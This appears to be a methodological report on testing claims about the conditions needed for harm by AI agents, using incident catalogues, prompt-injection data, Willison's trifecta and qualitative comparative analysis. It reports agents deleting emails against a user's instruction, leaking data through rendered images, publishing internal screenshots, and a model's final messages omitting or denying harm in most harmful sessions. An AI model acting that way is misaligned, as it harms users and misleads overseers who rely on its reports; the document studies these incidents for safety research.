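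The search produced 253 reports, which the agents compared with the most detailed sources they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

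Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for re-running, mainly because an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm. They include 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products and 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. The other 38 come from AI companies' own evaluations and from reports of attack campaigns. Wang and colleagues recorded whether each incident involved an attacker, which lets us test the claim that AI agents do harm only when somebody attacks them.

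| Incidents | Total | With an attacker | Necessity consistency of "an attacker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated by researchers | 89 | 88 | 0.99 |
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 10 | 0.14 |

The demonstrations could hardly have produced a counterexample to the claim, because a researcher who demonstrates an attack is the attacker. Taken alone, they make the claim look almost universally true, but the incidents in the wild contain 62 counterexamples. In one, a personal assistant lost track of its user's instruction to only suggest deletions and deleted more than 200 emails.

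Pooling the two groups gives 0.61, which describes neither group and depends on how many incidents of each kind the search found. Across all 199 incidents, the share with an attacker present also changed over time, from 0.79 in 2025 (50 of 63) to 0.43 in the first ten months of 2026 (59 of 136).

A biased sample can still refute a claim that a condition is necessary, since one genuine counterexample is enough however it was found, but it cannot show how common the exceptions are. The figures therefore refute the claim that harm by AI agents requires an attacker, but they do not show that attackers cause only 14% of real harm. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the catalogue probably over-represents the incidents that people like to write about.

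The figures also don't refute Willison's trifecta, which is a claim about data theft. Theft requires an attacker, but the most common harm in the wild was data loss (32 of the 72 incidents). For example, the assistant that deleted the emails did not send them to anyone. The catalogue also includes coding agents that published internal screenshots in public repositories without any injected instruction. These cases count against the claim that every unauthorised disclosure needs an attacker, but not against the trifecta, because nobody set out to steal the screenshots.

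To test the trifecta, a researcher would have to pick out the data thefts and record whether each agent read untrusted content, had access to private data and could send data out. The catalogue's labels do not cover these conditions. The demonstrations would supply plenty of cases, since 76 of them were prompt injections and 44 of those disclosed data. But researchers who stage such attacks probably choose agents that meet all three conditions, so finding no exceptions among those 44 would prove little.

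### Deciding whether a condition was present

Researchers have to decide whether the condition held in each case, and a little flexibility in those decisions can protect almost any claim from refutation. Geddes accepted that Mexico and Nicaragua might count as threatened under a different measure of foreign threat, but noted that dozens of countries that had no revolution would count too. Dion replies that those extra countries are irrelevant to the claim that threat is necessary for revolution.

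Threatened countries that had no revolution do not refute the claim that revolution requires a threat, but they make it less informative. If nearly every country counts as threatened, nearly every revolution will follow a threat by chance, and the researcher needs about 30 cases instead of five. Dion recognises this problem and thinks the hardest critic to answer is one who suspects that a brief search would find a state crisis anywhere.

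The usual protection is to settle the definitions before reading the cases. If a case later requires a definition to change, the coders should recode every case using the new definition, including the harmless ones.

It can still be worthwhile to re-examine a case that doesn't seem to fit. The economic historian Robert Fogel wondered why economic arguments against slavery had gained ground in the United States during a period that other historians considered prosperous. He found that the general prosperity had hidden a depression among northern workers, which he would have missed if he had dismissed the period as an exception. But investigators may search hard for a missing condition only in cases that seem to contradict their claim, so they should search equally hard in the cases that already fit.

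A worse error is to infer the condition from the harm, for example by reasoning that because someone stole the data, the agent must have read something malicious. Then no theft can be a counterexample, and the consistency will be 1.0 whatever happened. The evidence for the condition has to be something that would exist even without the theft, such as the agent's settings or a log of what it read.

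Blind coding helps to prevent knowledge of the outcome from influencing how a case is coded. One person removes the outcome from each case description, and another decides whether the condition held. This can be difficult with press reports, because the harm is usually the reason for the article. In that situation, researchers can at least use coders who do not know which claim the study is testing.

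Two coders should also work separately, and measure their agreement before they discuss any differences. Raw agreement can flatter them. When an AI model labelled the 72 incidents in the wild again, without seeing the earlier labels, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them, or 91.7%. But most of the incidents had no attacker, so two coders with these habits would agree about 74% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

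kappa = (0.917 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.68

The check was not fully independent, because the same model had earlier settled disagreements between the two original labellers, which were also AI models. But even if all six disagreements were incidents with an attacker that the catalogue had missed, the consistency would rise only from 0.14 to 0.22. One author also read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the labels every time. By the 3/n rule, the error rate could still be nearly 10%.

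Scores like these call for some caution. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. Two coders' agreement on a random sample of 150 was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure, on a similar measure called Krippendorff's alpha. By convention, a score above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones, so the team treated its findings about failures as provisional. A test of necessity is especially sensitive to coding errors, because a single error can create or hide a counterexample. Researchers should therefore check any apparent counterexample against the original sources.

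Coders also need to mark "unknown" separately from "absent". Suppose that in 40 thefts, reports confirm the condition in 30, rule it out in 2, and do not mention it in 8. Coding those 8 as absent could create up to eight false counterexamples, and coding them as present could hide up to eight real ones. The necessity consistency could be anything from 30/40 (0.75) to 38/40 (0.95), so analysts should give both figures.

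When Wang and colleagues re-ran some reported attacks, no data leaked at first. For four of these attacks, the reports had omitted that the product displayed images in the agent's replies, which sent the data to the attacker without a click. A coder who took this omission to mean that the agent had no way to send data out would have recorded four false counterexamples to the trifecta.

One of the labelling schemes on the AI Incident Database marks each label as "known" or "potential" and keeps the passage that supports it. Jiao and colleagues left out 112 incidents (8.4%) from their counts of harm to the individual child because the reports did not support any category.

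### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly from the press, about AI systems of every kind. It had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). It includes near misses as well as actual harm, so a researcher has to remove the near misses before testing a claim about harm. One entry can also cover several harmful events.

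Other collections differ in size and method. Of the incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A search confined to one source could therefore miss most of the relevant cases. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports. MIT warns that some classifications will be wrong and that users should treat any patterns as indicative. Because the tracker uses the same reports, its agreement with the database is not independent confirmation.

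For AI agents, Wang and colleagues describe the Agent Incident Registry, which has 487 labeled records, including 92 safety failures without an adversary. They also cite a study that extracted 547 safety failures from 16,586 problem reports about coding tools. Users of the tools submitted these reports, so they may include failures that weren't newsworthy enough for the press to cover.

| Collection | Contents | What to watch for in a test of necessity |
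|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,200 entries in October 2025, all kinds of AI | Near misses; preference for newsworthy harm |
| MIT tracker | The same reports, classified by a language model | Not an independent sample |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records about AI agents | Labels that nobody has tested by re-running the incident |
| ROGUE-AI catalogue | 199 eligible incidents with AI agents | Demonstrations mixed with harm in the wild |

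Press coverage favours harms that attract attention or fit a current debate. Hoffmann adds that some harms, such as the effects of AI companions on people's relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents. If a condition is necessary for sudden, visible harms but not for slow ones, an incident database will make it look necessary for both.

Reports also tend to omit facts that a coder needs. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and agreed with earlier critics that media reports generally lack technical detail. The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had such a response. Reports about agents seldom give the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or what the agent read just before the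 harmful step.

The agent's own account of an incident is unreliable. In ROGUE-AI's re-runs, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Compulsory reporting would also leave gaps, since Paeth and colleagues note that a system's logs may be inadequate, corrupted or destroyed.

Researchers can often use better sources than news reports. In ROGUE-AI's catalogue, only 29 of the 199 eligible incidents are documented by news reports alone. For the others, the search found a source closer to the event, such as a company's own analysis, a security advisory or the victim's account.

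## Comparing many cases with qualitative comparative analysis

After coding their cases, researchers can use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, to find which combinations of conditions occur with the harm. The original version treats each condition as either present or absent in each case. Later versions also allow conditions to be partly present.

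The following example is invented. A researcher has coded forty AI agents for three conditions, worded so that a case could refute them:

- U: the agent had read text from an outsider.
- P: the agent was connected to a store of private data.
- E: the agent could reach addresses off an approved list.

The outcome is that somebody stole data through the agent. The researcher sorts the agents into a truth table with one row for each possible combination of conditions.

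| U | P | E | Agents | Thefts | Share robbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | no | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| yes | no | yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | – | – |
| no | no | no | 0 | – | – |

Each added condition doubles the number of rows. Three conditions give 8 rows, five give 32 and ten give 1,024, so a long list of conditions leaves most of the table empty.

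### Testing for necessity

For each condition, the researcher calculates three numbers:

necessity consistency = thefts with the condition / all thefts

coverage = thefts with the condition / all agents with the condition

relevance of necessity (RoN) = agents without the condition / (all agents − thefts with the condition)

For condition U, 19 of the 20 robbed agents had read outside text, so consistency is 19/20. Of all 40 agents, 33 had read outside text, so coverage is 19/33. The remaining 7 had not, so the RoN is 7/(40 − 19).

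| Condition | Consistency | Coverage | RoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| P | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| All three together | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

*Realists and Idealists in QCA* (Schneider, 2018) gives the usual threshold for calling a condition necessary as a consistency of at least 0.9. Each condition passes, and so do all three together, although two of the twenty thefts lacked a condition. The threshold allows for errors in the data, which is reasonable for describing a pattern, but a developer who plans to rely on removing one condition needs to know whether those two exceptions are data errors.

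Even P's perfect score is based on only 20 thefts, so exceptions could still occur in up to 14% of thefts (the 95% upper bound from the exact form of the 3/n rule).

Researchers should also test a conjunctive claim as a whole. The textbook chapter *Analysis of necessity* points out that two conditions can each pass the test while their combination fails it, because the exceptions occur in different cases. If three conditions each score 0.90 and no theft lacks more than one of them, only 70% of thefts had all three.

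Coverage and RoN help identify conditions that pass only because they are common. Coverage is low when many agents had the condition and were not robbed. RoN is low when few agents lacked the condition, which left little chance of finding a robbed agent without it. In the example, only 7 of 40 agents lacked U.

A researcher can also test how likely the pattern is to arise by chance, as *Analysis of necessity* does with Fisher's exact test. If reading outside text were unrelated to theft, at most one of the 7 agents without U would be among the 20 robbed ones in 4.6% of random arrangements. The figure is 0.4% for both P and E. The forty agents therefore give weaker evidence about U than about E, although both have a consistency of 0.95.

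A low RoN means that the sample contains few cases in which the condition was missing, and that the researcher should look for more. Removing the condition may still prevent the harm. A blanket can put out a wood fire by cutting off its air, even though nearly every pile of wood has air around it. The added cases have to be ones in which the harm was possible. If the researcher added sixty pocket calculators with none of the three conditions, the RoN of U would rise from 0.33 to 0.83 without any new evidence about agents.

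### Following up the two exceptions

One of the exceptions is a theft from an agent coded as unable to reach any address off the approved list. The researcher should go back to the agent's settings and logs. Suppose the researcher finds that the product displayed images in the agent's replies, which let the thief receive data through an image's address. The coder missed this channel, so the case moves to the top row, which now has 19 thefts among 21 agents. The consistency of E rises to 1.00.

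If the logs show that the thief used an approved address, as in the attack on Claude Cowork, the coder was right and the case refutes the claim about E, even with a consistency of 0.95.

The other exception is a theft from an agent that had read no outside text. Perhaps it had stored some in an earlier session, in which case the coder looked at too short a period. But suppose the owner had installed a plug-in whose own code copied the files out. This is a second path to theft, and the researcher could add a condition M, for a malicious plug-in, and rewrite the claim:

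theft only if P and E and (U or M)

If the first exception was a coding error, the new claim fits all twenty thefts. But the researcher wrote the claim to fit those thefts, so it needs a test on new cases. The researcher also has to check the other thefts for malicious plug-ins. Some of the agents in those thefts may have read outside text that played no part in the theft, and U's score would then be high partly because it counts thefts that U did not help to cause.

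### Testing for sufficiency and simplifying

To find sufficient combinations, the researcher looks along the rows. A combination counts as sufficient if a large enough share of its cases had the outcome, and a common threshold is 0.8. Only the top row passes, with 18 thefts among 20 agents:

U and P and E → theft

This result accounts for 18 of the 20 thefts, so its coverage is 0.90.

The next step, Boolean minimisation, merges rows that differ in only one condition. If two rows have the same result whether or not a condition is present, that condition makes no difference there and drops out. With only one row leading to theft there is nothing to merge, but the researcher can also analyse the agents that escaped. In all five of the other observed rows, at least 80% of agents did. Two of these rows are "U and P and not E" and "U and not P and not E", which merge into "U and not E". Merging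 all five as far as possible gives:

(U and not P) or (P and not U) or (P and not E) → no theft

Replacing the last part with "U and not E" gives an equally short answer that fits the same rows, so a researcher should report both answers.

### Combinations that nobody has observed

Neither answer is as simple as Willison's advice that removing any one of the three features prevents the attack. To reach that advice, the researcher has to assume something about the two empty rows, which represent agents with only an external channel and agents with none of the three. If agents of both kinds would escape theft, the result shortens to:

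not U or not P or not E → no theft

The assumption is easy to defend here, since neither kind of agent has private data to steal. Ragin calls this an easy counterfactual. The result still needs care, because the analysis treats "not U" as sufficient for safety even though one of the seven agents without U was robbed.

Other assumptions are harder to defend. Suppose the researcher had never found the five agents with P and E but without U. All 19 remaining thefts would then involve U, giving it a perfect consistency of 1.00. Software that looks for the shortest answer is free to assume that the missing agents would have been robbed. It could then merge the missing row with the top row:

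P and E → theft

This formula omits U, even though every observed theft involved it. The researcher had no evidence on whether keeping outside text away from the agent would help, but a reader who took the formula as a list of the necessary conditions would conclude that doing so is pointless.

Something similar happened with real data in Stokke's study of ten attempts to improve fishing practices by shaming those responsible, which Cooper and Glaesser (2016) discuss in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*. Stokke coded five conditions, and only 8 of the 32 possible combinations occurred. All five successful attempts had the backing of official scientific advice, but the shortest answer left that condition out. It was that shaming works if the change demanded is not inconvenient, or if the target both needs future deals and faces political costs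 at home. To get this answer, the software assumed success in 16 combinations that nobody had observed, 10 of which lacked scientific advice.

Researchers therefore report up to three solutions. The complex solution uses no unobserved combinations, the parsimonious solution uses any that shorten the answer, and the intermediate solution uses only those that theory supports. For Stokke's data, the intermediate solution restores scientific advice to both paths.

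The political scientists Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann proposed a stricter procedure, called enhanced standard analysis. The researcher first tests for necessary conditions, then rules out any assumption that the outcome would occur without them. Cooper and Glaesser object that this rule can produce contradictions. In Stokke's data, every success had scientific advice and every failure involved an inconvenient demand, so the rule treats the advice as necessary for success and the demand as necessary for failure. An attempt with neither would have to both fail and succeed, unless such attempts are impossible, and Cooper and Glaesser see no obvious reason why they would be.

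There is little evidence for the two claims of necessity, because only two attempts lacked scientific advice and only three made a convenient demand. The safest way to test a conjunctive claim is to test for necessity directly on the observed cases and use an empty row to decide which cases to look for next.

### Coincidence analysis

Coincidence analysis is a related method that looks for INUS conditions, the kind of cause Mackie described. Baumgartner and Ambühl's *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis* presents a version that tests single conditions for sufficiency, then pairs, then larger combinations, and keeps a combination only if no part of it is sufficient alone. It then joins the sufficient conditions and combinations with "or" until together they account for enough of the cases, and leaves out any that are redundant.

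Because the software starts with the smallest combinations, it does not have to fill in empty rows and then simplify. It can also look for chains, in which the outcome of one step is a condition of the next. Baumgartner and Ambühl illustrate this with Downing's theory of how liberal democracy arose in early modern Europe. In his theory, commercial wealth, foreign alliances, protective geography or resources from abroad could each let a country avoid a military revolution. A country that avoided one and had a history of medieval constitutionalism became a liberal democracy. QCA treats only one factor as the outcome, so it would not find the whole chain in a single analysis.

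With the forty agents and a threshold of 0.8, coincidence analysis gives the same path as QCA, "U and P and E". If the researcher lowers the threshold to 0.75, coincidence analysis drops U. Attackers robbed 19 of the 25 agents with P and E, or 76%, so that pair now counts as sufficient without U. QCA would still keep U, because it tests each full row separately, and attackers robbed only one of the five agents with P and E but without U.

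Baumgartner and Ambühl warn that lower thresholds raise the chance of false causal conclusions. They add that a factor's absence from a model means only that these data contain no evidence that it matters, not that it is irrelevant. U is an example, since the row without it contains four agents that escaped. In their benchmark tests, coincidence analysis did better than QCA on flawed data, but they developed coincidence analysis themselves.

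### A study of hospital incidents

Safety researchers have used QCA on accidents. Lehesvuo and Nordin (2026), in *Laadullinen vertaileva analyysi terveydenhuollon vaaratapahtumiin myötävaikuttavista tekijöistä*, a Finnish study of patient safety, compared 20 serious incidents at one hospital between 2017 and 2023. In 11 of them the patient came to harm, and the other 9 were near misses. Lehesvuo and Nordin coded five conditions:

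- poor communication among staff;
- poor communication between staff and patient;
- an active error, such as a wrong dose, a late diagnosis or inadequate monitoring;
- problems with staffing or workload;
- missing or unworkable procedures.

All 11 harms involved an active error. So did 5 of the 9 near misses, which gives active error a consistency of 1.00, a coverage of 0.69 and an RoN of 0.44. Lehesvuo and Nordin found three paths to harm:

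| Path | Share of harms |
|---|---|
| Active error, with no reported problem in staff communication or procedures | 45% |
| Active error and staffing problems, with no reported communication problem of either kind | 27% |
| Active error and poor communication with the patient, with no reported problem in staff communication or staffing | 18% |

The study's design made its result for active errors likely. It defines adverse events as harm that staff could have prevented, which comes close to requiring that somebody made a mistake. All 11 harms also had at least a preliminary investigation report, while 8 of the 9 near misses had only the original notification, and investigators who spend longer on a case will find more errors in it.

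Surprisingly, every path to harm includes the absence of problems in staff communication. Lehesvuo and Nordin suggest that hospitals may have improved such communication in recent years, or that the reports failed to mention the problems. Their published table of cases points to another explanation, which is that the harms involving poor staff communication dropped out of the analysis. Three of the 11 harms involved it, but they share their combinations of conditions with near misses, so two rows of the truth table have contradictory results. The three paths cover only the other 8 harms.

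The study reports a consistency of 1.0 for all combinations, which would be impossible if it had included the contradictory rows. Researchers usually treat a contradictory row as a sign that a condition is missing or a case is miscoded, and go back to the cases. Anyone reading a QCA can make the same check if the researchers have published the full table.

### What exists for AI incidents

No published QCA appears to test which conditions are necessary for harm from AI systems. Business researchers have used fuzzy-set QCA to study which ethical failings in AI incidents are associated with stock market losses, but that is a different outcome.

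De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, started from 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database and identified 214 incidents that involved particular work tasks. They had a language model judge whether each incident would still have happened if the AI system had lacked a trait that workers did not want, such as being too imaginative. By this test, unwanted traits caused 179 of the 214 incidents. The study examines traits one at a time and includes no uses of AI that went without incident, so it cannot show which combinations lead to harm.

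*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies logic much like QCA's to single test failures. If a system crashes in a scene with several obstacles, the method looks for a smallest set of obstacles that is enough to cause a crash when the others are removed. There may be more than one such set. Engineers can then keep those obstacles and vary the rest of the scene to produce more failures of the same kind. Testers who can build scenes can create combinations that nobody has observed, which is a great advantage over working from incident reports.

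Incident databases supply few of the harmless cases that QCA needs for comparison. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) notes that nobody knows how many AI systems are in use, and that not all incidents reach the databases. A researcher can calculate necessity consistency from harmful cases alone, but coverage, RoN and every test of sufficiency require harmless cases too. Near misses can serve as some of these, as they did in the Finnish study, although something has already gone wrong in each one.

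The labels are often unsuitable for QCA as well. Jiao and colleagues labeled each incident only with the failure most directly behind the harm. That is enough for counting failures, and they avoid causal claims. QCA would need a yes or no for every condition in every incident, including conditions that seemed unimportant.

Better data may come from companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect full records of incidents with their own systems. Outsiders cannot analyse these records unless the companies share them. The paper cites the EU AI Act, which requires providers of AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A regulator comparing these reports with QCA would have to ask every provider the same yes-or-no questions, and would also need answers about similar systems that caused no harm.

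### Coding errors and chance results

With so few cases, a single coding decision can change the result. If a second coder decided that one of the 18 thefts in the top row had no external channel, the consistency of all three conditions together would fall from 0.90 to 0.85, below the threshold. Coders of AI incidents disagree often enough to make this a realistic worry. Researchers can change the doubtful codes one at a time, repeat the analysis each time and report the range of results. They should also name any single case that the conclusion depends on.

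De Souter (2024), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, argues that the standard measures also overlook some evidence. Necessity consistency uses only the cases with the outcome. De Souter proposes adding the share of cases without the condition that also lacked the outcome. Researchers who evaluate yes-or-no predictions call this ratio negative predictive value. For U it is 6 out of 7, or 0.86, which is a useful warning when consistency is 0.95. In De Souter's simulations, the added measures helped identify correct models. But they share a weakness with RoN, because adding sixty calculators to the cases would raise the figure for U to 0.99.

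A condition can also appear necessary by chance. Suppose 90% of agents have a feature unrelated to theft. In about two-thirds of samples of twenty thefts, that feature will reach a consistency of 0.9. RoN and Fisher's test offer some protection against this kind of false result.

The more conditions a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one will appear necessary by chance. Suppose a researcher studies five thefts and tests ten irrelevant conditions, each present in half of all agents. There is a 48% chance that at least one condition will be present in all five thefts or absent from all five, and so appear necessary. If the researcher also joins every two conditions with "or", allowing either to be negated (such as "A or not B"), there are 180 more statements to test, and about 43 of them will fit all five thefts by chance.

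*Analysis of necessity* describes a software function that does such a search, and warns that relying on it without theory is like fishing for results. Testing a claim that someone else wrote down in advance largely avoids this problem, because there is only one claim to test. The problem returns if the claim fails and the researcher searches the same cases for a replacement.

### The dispute over separate necessity tests

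Researchers also disagree about whether to test for necessity separately at all, and the dispute centres on statements containing "or". Thiem (2015), in *Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions*, argued that researchers had arbitrarily tested only single conditions, since "A or B" can logically be necessary too. Schneider and Wagemann had found two necessary conditions, literacy and political stability, in a well-known dataset about the survival of European democracies between the world wars. Thiem searched the same dataset without the restriction and found eight minimal necessary conditions, mostly statements with "or", which together ruled out every assumption about unobserved combinations.

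Enhanced standard analysis would then leave the researcher with the complex solution, even though the method was meant to improve on the shorter ones. Thiem repeated the exercise with data from 21 published studies. In 29 of the 32 analyses where the question arose, the necessity tests blocked every assumption that would have simplified the result.

In reply to a later version of this argument, Schneider said that Thiem had found so many necessary conditions by dropping the usual standards. Thiem had lowered the consistency threshold to 0.75 for the published studies, and had disregarded relevance and whether the statements meant anything. One statement was that a surviving democracy had to be "economically developed or not urbanised". This has a consistency of 0.96 for democracies that survived and 0.95 for those that did not, so it describes nearly every country in the data. Schneider also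 requires that the parts of an "or" statement belong to a broader concept that the researcher can name. With the forty agents, "outside text or a malicious plug-in" might meet this requirement, because both are material that an attacker controls.

Some of Schneider's opponents consider separate necessity tests redundant, because the shortest QCA solution should already contain all the paths to the outcome and so be necessary as a whole. Schneider checked this with 84 analyses of the same 21 datasets. Only 17 of the analyses produced a single solution that passed the thresholds for both necessity and sufficiency.

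Schneider's position is more practical for testing claims about AI harm. The person making the claim has usually named the conditions and given reasons for them, so the tester need not search through hundreds of "or" statements. Thiem's more basic point still holds despite the reply. A necessary condition need not be a cause, just as smoke always accompanies a wood fire but does not cause it.

### From pattern to cause

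Baumgartner and Ambühl accept that necessity and sufficiency are only patterns of occurrence. Their method treats a pattern as causal only after removing every redundant part, and even then the conclusion can be wrong if the researcher has left out a cause. They regard low coverage as a warning sign because it means unmeasured causes produced many of the outcomes. Cooper and Glaesser note that researchers still debate whether QCA establishes causes or only describes complicated patterns.

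An unmeasured cause could mislead the researcher in the example of the forty agents. Suppose thieves prefer popular products, and popular products usually have all three features. Agents with only two features might then have escaped because nobody tried to rob them. The truth table would look the same, but removing a feature from a popular agent would not protect it. The researcher could check for this by recording which agents thieves had tried to rob and repeating the analysis with only those.

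## Testing how much of a condition is needed

Many AI developers assume in their safety policies that a model can't cause certain harms until it is capable enough. In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable because it should lack the capabilities needed to cause such harm.

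Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, applies similar reasoning to sabotage by AI systems. As long as the risk is only plausible, a developer's argument for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the features that twelve developers' policies share.

These claims of necessity concern how much of a condition is needed. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google has a lower "tracked" capability level for significant harm and a critical level for severe harm. Testing whether such harm requires a model with some capability would be pointless, because every current chatbot can answer some chemistry questions.

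The wording of the levels also makes them hard to test. Google defines its critical level for cyberattacks as enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because the harm defines the level, the claim that severe harm requires reaching that level is true by definition. A test needs a separate measure of capability, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

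### What a yes-or-no test misses

In this invented example, a developer scores both a model's hacking ability and the harm from a cyberattack from 0 to 10. The developer claims that when attackers use a model, the harm never exceeds the model's capability by more than 4 points. A researcher then scores ten attacks, including one that failed completely:

| Attack | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
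|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Harm (y) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

All ten attacks fit the claim. A yes-or-no test requires a cut-off on each scale. If "high" means above 5 on both, five attacks caused high harm but only two of those, G and J, involved a highly capable model, so the necessity consistency is 2/5, or 0.40. If the researcher instead counts any capability of 2 or more as high, the consistency is 1.00. Neither result shows that harm at level 10 needs more capability than harm at level 6.

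### Fuzzy-set QCA

Fuzzy-set QCA gives each case a membership score from 0 to 1 for each condition and for the outcome. Converting raw data into these scores is called calibration. Vis and Dul (2018) explain in *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree* that the researcher chooses three anchors: the values at which a case is fully outside the set (0), fully inside it (1), and neither in nor out (0.5). These choices should be based on knowledge of the subject.

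A condition is perfectly necessary in this method if every case has at least as much of the condition as of the outcome. The formula for necessity consistency measures how close the data come to this:

necessity consistency = sum of min(x, y) / sum of y

For each case, min(x, y) is the smaller of the two scores. A case adds its full y score to the numerator if x is at least as large as y, and only its x score otherwise. If all the scores are 0 or 1, the formula gives the same result as a yes-or-no test.

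Suppose the researcher simply divides the scores for the ten attacks by 10. Attack D then has a capability of 0.3 and a harm of 0.7, so it adds 0.3 to the numerator and 0.7 to the denominator. Across all ten attacks, the ratio is 3.3/5.4, or 0.61. This is well below the usual standard of 0.9, so the researcher would conclude that capability is not necessary for harm.

Different anchors would reverse this conclusion. Suppose the researcher counts a capability of 6 or more as fully inside the set of capable models, and harm of 4 or less as fully outside the set of serious attacks, perhaps because attackers can do that much harm without a model. Attack D then scores 0.5 on both, and the consistency for all ten attacks is 1.00. The researcher should therefore fix the anchors before looking at the results, and report how much the results would change under other reasonable anchors.

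### Necessary condition analysis

Necessary condition analysis (NCA) estimates how much of a condition is needed for a given level of an outcome. In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, Dul (2026) stresses that no other factor can make up for having too little of the condition.

The researcher plots each case with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If a high outcome needs a lot of the condition, the upper-left corner will be empty, because cases there would have a high outcome with little of the condition. The researcher draws a ceiling line between the empty corner and the cases. *Data analysis*, a chapter from the online predecessor of Dul's book, recommends a step-shaped ceiling for scales with few levels and a straight one where the border of the empty corner looks linear. The straight ceiling is a trend line through the cases nearest the corner,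 so some cases may be above it.

In the example, attacks A, C, D, F and G lie exactly on the line

y = 4 + x

and the others lie below it. The line starts at a harm of 4 and reaches the maximum of 10 at a capability of 6. The empty area above it is a triangle 6 wide and 6 high, with an area of 18. The whole plot has an area of 10 × 10 = 100. The effect size is the empty area divided by the possible area:

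effect size = 18 / 100 = 0.18

A step-shaped ceiling through the same cases gives 0.23. Researchers commonly treat an effect size above 0.1 as large enough to matter, but it is an average over the whole plot. A developer who wants to prevent a particular level of harm needs the bottleneck table, which lists points on the ceiling line:

| Level of harm | Capability needed | Attacks with less capability |
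|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | None | – |
| 5 | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 of 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 of 10 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 of 10 |

If the line is right, a model with a capability below 3 cannot contribute to an attack that causes harm at level 7. Such a model can still contribute to an attack that causes harm at level 4, as in attack A. A capability of 6 allows the worst harm but does not guarantee it, since attack H involved a more capable model and did no harm.

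A bottleneck table can also include several conditions, so it is useful for conjunctive claims. In one example from *Data analysis*, researchers found that salespeople needed both ambition and sociability for high sales. On scales from 0 to 100, sales up to 40 needed neither trait, while sales of 50 or 60 needed only ambition. Sales of 70 needed ambition of at least 29.4 and sociability of at least 23.2. Similarly, an AI harm might need only one condition when it is mild and three when it is severe, so anyone claiming that it needs several conditions has to specify the level of severity.

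### Could the corner be empty by chance?

NCA uses a permutation test to answer this. The software keeps the observed values of x and y but shuffles which x goes with which y, then recalculates the effect size. The p-value is the share of arrangements with an effect size at least as large as the observed one. Three cases have only 6 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Four cases have 24, which allows a p-value as low as 0.042, so a result below the usual 0.05 requires at least four cases. With many cases, the software uses a random sample of arrangements, such as 10,000.

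In the example, the developer stated the line in advance, so we can simplify the test by counting the arrangements that leave the area above the line empty. Of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements, 98,304 (2.7%) do. An empty corner would therefore be unlikely if capability and harm were unrelated.

However, the harm might be related to the condition without being limited by it. Taller people weigh more on average, so a plot of weight against height for fifty people may well have an empty upper-left corner and a low p-value. But a short person can weigh 150 kilograms, and a larger sample might include one. The test can't distinguish a requirement from an ordinary tendency, so the researcher also needs a reason why the harm would be impossible with less of the condition. Dul remarks that many articles using NCA conclude that a condition is necessary on evidence that is not always convincing.

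### When the two methods disagree

With membership scores calculated by dividing by 10, fuzzy-set QCA finds that capability is not necessary for harm in the ten attacks, while NCA finds that it is. The results differ because the methods compare the cases with different lines. Fuzzy-set QCA uses the diagonal, y = x, so harm at level 7 requires a capability of 7. Six of the ten attacks lie above the diagonal, which means their harm score is higher than their capability score. NCA derives the line from the data, and on that line harm at level 7 requires a capability of only 3.

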